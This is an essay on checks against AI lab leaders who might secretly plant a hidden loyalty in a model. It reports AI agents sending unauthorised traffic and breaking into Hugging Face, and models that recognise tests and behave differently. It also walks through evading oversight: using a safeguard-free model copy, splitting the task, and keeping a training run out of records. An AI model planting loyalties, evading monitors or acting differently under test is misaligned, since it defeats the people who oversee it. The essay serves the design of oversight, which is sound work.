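Companies already train their models to refuse some customers' requests. Forethought proposes that models also refuse the company's leaders if they ask for help breaking the law, evading the company's security or planting a hidden loyalty in another model. A model could also alert several outsiders if someone asked for help with a coup. This would restore some of the resistance a leader would have faced from the staff that AI replaced, and a model, unlike those staff, has no salary or shares to protect.

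Such rules are hard to write, because laws can be ambiguous and planting a loyalty in a model may not be illegal. An overcautious model would also slow ordinary work, giving the head of a lab a respectable reason to loosen the rules.

A more basic difficulty is that whoever trained the model can retrain it. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic's rules forbid its models to resist shutdown, and that Microsoft's draft code also forbids resisting correction. These rules are sensible precautions against a model with harmful goals of its own, but they also mean that if a model refuses an improper order, the chief can retrain it until it complies. A model's refusal would restrain a chief only if other people controlled the retraining.

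The table gives short answers to the five questions.

| Checker | Can see | Can block | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Most internal material at Anthropic, selected material at OpenAI | Nothing | The laboratory | Under Anthropic's rule, they may not depend on the laboratory | The laboratory, by ending access |
| Proposed supervisor | What an employee can see | Three listed actions | Not settled | A common fund | Not the laboratory |
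| Loyalty auditors | Ideally the model, its data and its code | Nothing | The laboratory, unless a law or customer intervenes | Not settled | The laboratory, unless a law or customer intervenes |
| Customers with several suppliers | How the systems behave in use | Their own purchases | Voters or owners | Taxpayers or owners | Voters or owners |
| Rivals | Released models | Nothing | Their own owners and boards | Their own customers and investors | Their own owners and boards |
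| Cloud providers | How many chips are busy | Use of their computers | Their own owners and boards | The laboratory, as a customer | The laboratory, by moving elsewhere |
| Employees | Their own part of the work | Their own labour | The laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory |
| Law-following AI | Whatever its users show it | Its own help | The laboratory, by training it | The laboratory | The laboratory, by retraining it |

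The existing checks with the most access to what happens inside a laboratory depend on that laboratory, while the more independent ones have little access. The supervisor would have both access and independence, but no laboratory has agreed to one.

### A secret order

Suppose a chief executive wants the next model to secretly obey them. They plan to add specially written examples late in its training and record the work as a routine adjustment.

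The chief first asks an AI research system to write the examples. If its makers trained it only to obey the law, it might agree. If they also trained it to refuse to plant loyalties, the chief could ask for a copy without safeguards, which laboratories sometimes keep for research, or divide the task into parts that look harmless. An automatic alert to outsiders would help, because switching to another copy would not undo it.

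An employee who controls access to the copy of the model without safeguards may refuse the chief, but the chief can replace the employee or change the access rules. If a second person has to approve any change to the training data, the chief needs an accomplice or a convincing excuse.

Suppose the training then takes 1,000 of the laboratory's 100,000 chips for a week. To the cloud provider, this looks like an ordinary week's work. The run is too small to reach the supervisor's threshold for training runs, so the supervisor's next chance to check the model comes when the laboratory wants to release it.

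METR's team at Anthropic might come across the examples or hear about them from a worried engineer, and could publish a warning. OpenAI's evaluators would probably not see them, because the company selects the runs and staff they examine. An auditor with all the data and code would have the best chance of finding the examples, unless the chief had removed them from the files.

After a model is released, rivals can question it but can't read its training data, the same limitation faced by the team that failed in the experiment. An army that used models from three suppliers would limit the damage even if it didn't know anything was wrong.

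Several of these checks would fail together because they rely on the laboratory's own records. Suppose the chief has an even chance of keeping the run out of the records, and each of five checkers catches 80 per cent of recorded runs and no unrecorded ones. Each checker then catches 40 per cent of runs overall. If their failures were independent, all five would miss the run only about 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵). Because they share the same records, all five miss it about 50 per cent of the time, and adding more checkers would barely help.

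Records that the chief cannot alter would help much more. If the cloud provider sent outsiders its own log of chip use, they could compare it with the laboratory's list of training runs, though they would notice this run only if they accounted for the last 1 per cent of the chips. If this cut the chief's chance of hiding the run from 50 to 10 per cent, the chance that everyone misses it would fall to about 10 per cent.

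### What AI changes

AI leaves less time for checking. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from their AI agents in May 2026, but didn't understand how serious it was until after an audit in July. By then the agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hadshar doubts that checks and balances developed over centuries to suit human speeds will work at the speed of AI.

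More information may not close the gap in knowledge either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six ways of overseeing AI or similar dangers, from rules on sentencing software to laboratories' voluntary promises. Sentencing software was simple enough for an expert to understand once its maker disclosed how it worked. An overseer who has every file on a frontier model may still misjudge it, because recent models can recognise a test and behave differently. Rost alone rated the six cases, and the laboratories' promises were also the weakest institution, so the comparison cannot show how much of the problem comes from the technology.

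Automation would also leave evaluators with fewer people to interview. An engineer with doubts might tell an outsider about the secret order, but an AI system loyal to the chief would not.

Laboratories expect to keep dealing with one another, as Murcia's farmers and New York's banks did. But most of the other conditions for mutual policing are missing. Most importantly, laboratories cannot see one another's unreleased models and would not have time to punish an offence afterwards.

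### Could AI help the overseers?

Rosenbacke and colleagues would address the problem of speed by making laboratories wait for reviews. Each laboratory would publish how long it took to build a new generation of models and how long an independent team took to check it, and would commit in advance to the reviews it must finish before its next major step. Checking could then be slower than building, but a laboratory that followed this rule alone would fall behind its rivals.

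AI could also speed up the checking. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of its own models' tests and found three break-ins, and later a fourth. A person spending five minutes on each record would need almost six working years to check them all.

The early results are mixed. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents. They reported that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Newer models may do better, but an overseer who cannot check an AI's analysis has to trust the AI as well.

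AI might make laboratories more willing to open their files. Forethought suggests that an auditor could question an AI system that reads a laboratory's secret data but cannot reveal it. That would weaken the argument that access must stay narrow to protect trade secrets. The auditors would have to be sure that the laboratory had not tampered with the system, since a chief who can plant a loyalty in one model can plant it in the auditors' system too. A rival laboratory's model would be safer from such tampering, but it would have to run on isolated computers so that it could not send the secrets back to the rival.

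Hadshar hopes that AI will help many people coordinate against a small group that is gathering power, though the same tools would help plotters coordinate. Auditing mainly requires that the overseers' AI not be much weaker than the laboratory's. Forethought therefore wants laboratories to share their research systems with auditors before AI becomes capable enough to help with a coup.
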